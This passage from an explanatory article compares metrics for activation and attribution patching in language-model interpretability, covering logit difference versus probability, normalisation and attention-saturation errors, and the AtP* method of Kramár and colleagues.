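A component that favours Mary and one that favours names in general have nearly the same effect on Mary's centred logit, because names are only 2% of the vocabulary. The second component also raises Mary's log-probability, by an amount that depends on the model's prediction. If names initially had a total probability of only 10%, the increase would be 1.51.

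Which of these is right depends on the question. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, argue that a head that boosts all names shouldn't count as part of the mechanism for choosing between them, and recommend the logit difference partly because it leaves such heads out. But the logit difference between two names is no use for explaining why GPT-2 continued with a name rather than "the".

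Nanda also suggests intermediate targets, such as John's logit minus either the average or the log-sum-exp of the logits of 1,000 common names. These targets still remove a uniform boost to all those names. Unlike Mary − John, they would credit a component that raised John and Mary but no other name, for example by copying names from earlier in the prompt.

### Comparisons with probability

There are also practical arguments for the logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that each component adds to the residual stream and therefore, apart from normalisation, to the logit difference. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 contributes 1 to the difference in every context. Its effect on the probability depends on what the other components add, since raising a logit by 2 can increase a probability by one percentage point or by forty.

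Zhang and Nanda tested whether this matters. They patched the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 500 prompts like Nanda's, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. Earlier work had found two heads, known as negative name movers, that lower the logit of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda detected both when they measured effects by the logit difference, but missed one, head 10 in layer 11, when they used the probability of the correct name.

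Probability missed this head because the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head needed an effect below −0.027 to be detected, and this one had −0.022. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005. Probability then missed both heads, while the logit difference could still detect them.

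This is a convincing argument against using probability as the metric, but it isn't evidence about the shared component, because probability doesn't contain one. It also doesn't favour the logit difference over the log-probability, which has no lower limit either. The third metric in the comparison, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from that of the clean run. It also detected both heads in the first experiment.

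In a second comparison, the choice of metric changed where a computation appeared to happen. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", to test an earlier claim that GPT-2 XL recalls such facts at the last token of the subject. They patched groups of five neighbouring feed-forward layers. The table gives the total effect of patching at the last subject token divided by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

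| How the second prompt differs | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject, such as the Colosseum | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With the noise, the two metrics even rank the tokens' importance differently. Part of this discrepancy could come from the foil, so we can't yet conclude that the logit difference gives the true location.

Nanda noticed that, when the target is the Paris logit minus the Rome logit, patches have large effects at the "se" of "Colosseum", which lines up with the "el" of "Eiffel", and at the last token. He suspects that GPT-2 recognises the Colosseum at "se" and the Eiffel Tower at the last token. If so, a patch at "se" only destroys information about the Colosseum, while a patch at the last token brings in information about the Eiffel Tower. Both patches raise the logit difference.

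### When the difference rises for the wrong reason

A logit difference can rise because the correct token's logit rises or because the foil's falls. The corrupted model usually favours the foil strongly, so almost any damage to the model will tend to lower the foil's logit. In an extreme case, setting all the logits to zero would raise $T$ from −3 to 0, which counts as restoring half of the clean behaviour even though the patched model would have no preference for any token.

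*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends checking the two answers' logits or log-probabilities separately. Raw logits include the shared component that the logit difference cancels, so centred logits are the better choice. Log-probabilities have a related problem, because lowering John's logit raises Mary's log-probability. In the table of four components, subtracting 2 from John's logit raises Mary's log-probability by 0.68.

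For the factual prompts, Nanda suggests that Paris minus Berlin might be the most principled target. Neither prompt is about Berlin, so a patch that merely stops the model from recalling Rome shouldn't change this difference much. The difference would still cancel the effects of components that favour capital cities in general.

The difference also doesn't show whether either token is likely. A patch could raise $T$ from −3 to 3 while the combined probability of the two names fell from 0.6 to 0.001. The score would be perfect, although the patched model would almost never produce either name. Reporting the combined probability next to the logit difference would reveal this drop and take no extra compute.

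Kramár and colleagues mention a related difficulty with choosing the foil. In one of their corrupted prompts, Michael and Jessica go to the bar and Ashley gives someone a drink. Michael and Jessica are equally sensible continuations, so treating one of them as the alternative answer is somewhat arbitrary. Kramár and colleagues used the negative log-probability of the correct token for their main results, though they note that the logit difference might suit attribution patching better because it is linear in the final logits.

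Researchers in this area don't treat the logit difference as sufficient by itself. *How to use and interpret activation patching* advises computing several metrics, which takes little extra computation once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree. Nanda recommends the logit difference for choices between two answers, and the logit or log-probability of the correct answer for other tasks.

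### Errors in the approximation

Even with the right target, attribution patching can estimate the effect of a patch wrongly, because it assumes that $T$ changes linearly with the activation. Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on GPT-2 small. They agreed well for attention heads and the outputs of most layers, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first feed-forward layer.

Normalisation explains part of this. The gradient at the final residual vector is perpendicular to $r_{\text{corrupted}}$, so only $r_{\text{clean}}$ contributes to the estimate. If the two vectors have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, then, leaving out the constants $b$, the estimate is

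$$T_{\text{clean}} - c\,T_{\text{corrupted}}$$

instead of $T_{\text{clean}} - T_{\text{corrupted}}$. With $T$ at 3 and −3, the true change is 6. The estimate is 5.7 if $c$ is 0.9, and only 4.5 if $c$ is 0.5. Each earlier layer has its own normalisation, which can add further errors.

A possible remedy is to treat the length $|r|$ as a constant during the backward pass, which would make the estimate in this example exactly 6. Kramár and colleagues analysed this remedy in a model consisting only of a normalisation. It helped when the vectors had the same length and, with rare exceptions, when $c$ was below 0.5, but it often made the estimate worse when the two vectors were close together. It therefore suits patches of the whole residual stream better than patches of single heads. They didn't test it on a real model.

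Kramár and colleagues used Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters and patched in the opposite direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. They also studied two causes of false negatives, which are important components that get a low estimate. False negatives matter most because researchers can check the highest-ranked components with real patches, but they won't check components that seem unimportant.

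The first cause is saturated attention. An attention head uses a softmax to turn scores into a weight between 0 and 1 for every earlier position. If one score changes while the others stay fixed, its weight follows a sigmoid curve. Suppose the score falls from 8 to −2 relative to the others. The weight drops from 0.9997 to 0.12, but the linear estimate of the drop is only 0.003 because the slope at 8 is so small. Choosing a better target doesn't help, because backpropagation multiplies every target's gradient by that slope.

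Kramár and colleagues address this problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less computation than two more forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B with a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, it removed many of the false negatives.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and an opposing indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes an extra backward pass for each layer. They call the two remedies together AtP\*.

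The evidence that cancellation caused these false negatives is mixed. Of the three worst neuron false negatives that blocking corrected, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so it must have had another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes. A different target can change which components are affected by cancellation, but it can't guarantee that none are.

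### What a better target can fix

The choice of target does affect one source of approximation error, the final softmax. Suppose that on the clean prompt Mary has a probability of 0.99 and John has the rest, so the log-odds are 4.6. A patch that brings the log-odds down to 0 lowers Mary's log-probability by 0.68. But the gradient of the log-probability is only 0.01 times that of the logit difference, so the linear estimate is a fall of 0.046. The logit difference is linear in the logits, so its estimate would be correct if the rest of the model were linear too.

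Surprisingly, then, Kramár and colleagues found in their tests that their method isn't sensitive to the choice of target. They compared true and estimated rankings of components in Pythia-12B under three metrics, including the logit difference.

This is probably because they looked at rankings. If two names have nearly all the probability, the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the logit difference times a single number, which shrinks every component's estimate by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. With many plausible next tokens, the two targets could produce different rankings.

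Their test also can't show which target is best, because it compared each estimate with a true ranking that used the same metric. If a component raises the logit of every name, an estimate based on the raw logit could predict the component's effect on that logit perfectly, even though the raw logit might be the wrong metric for the question being studied.

The direction of patching made more difference. On the name task, AtP\* did notably worse when Kramár and colleagues patched clean activations into the corrupted run, as Nanda's example does. They have no satisfactory explanation for this. Their plots show the same problem with the logit difference, so changing the target isn't enough to avoid it.

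Some errors come from activation patching itself. If a model needs two activations together to produce "Mary", restoring either one alone does nothing, whichever target is used. An accurate estimate would then be zero for both, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Log-odds between two runs

Since $T$ equals $\log p(\text{Mary}) - \log p(\text{John})$, the estimate from attribution patching approximates a change in the model's log-odds of Mary against John. An estimate of 0.8 means the patch should multiply those odds by about 2.2. The estimate is for a finite change between two runs, whereas the gradient alone gives a rate for very small changes.

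The change does not directly measure how often each name follows such a sentence in real text. On an unpatched prompt, the model's log-odds may be close to the true ones, because the model is trained to match them. But a patched run inserts one activation from a story in which John gives the bag into a run on a story in which Mary does. Usually no actual prompt would produce this combination of activations, so there are no true log-odds to compare with the model's.

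Comparing two runs also cancels the prior log-odds of the two names, because their contribution is the same in both. John is two to three times as common as Mary, according to Nanda, and GPT-2's constants $b$ favour John by about 1, roughly the log of that ratio. That bias is a third of the average logit difference of 3, so it matters when someone divides the logit difference on a single prompt among the model's components. Subtracting John's logit from Mary's doesn't remove the bias, because the bias changes the odds between the names.

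A gradient with steep, small-scale errors could still make attribution patching inaccurate, because the method extends the slope at one point over the whole distance between two activations. But a researcher can check the estimates with twenty runs, by patching each of the twenty highest-ranked heads and measuring its actual effect.
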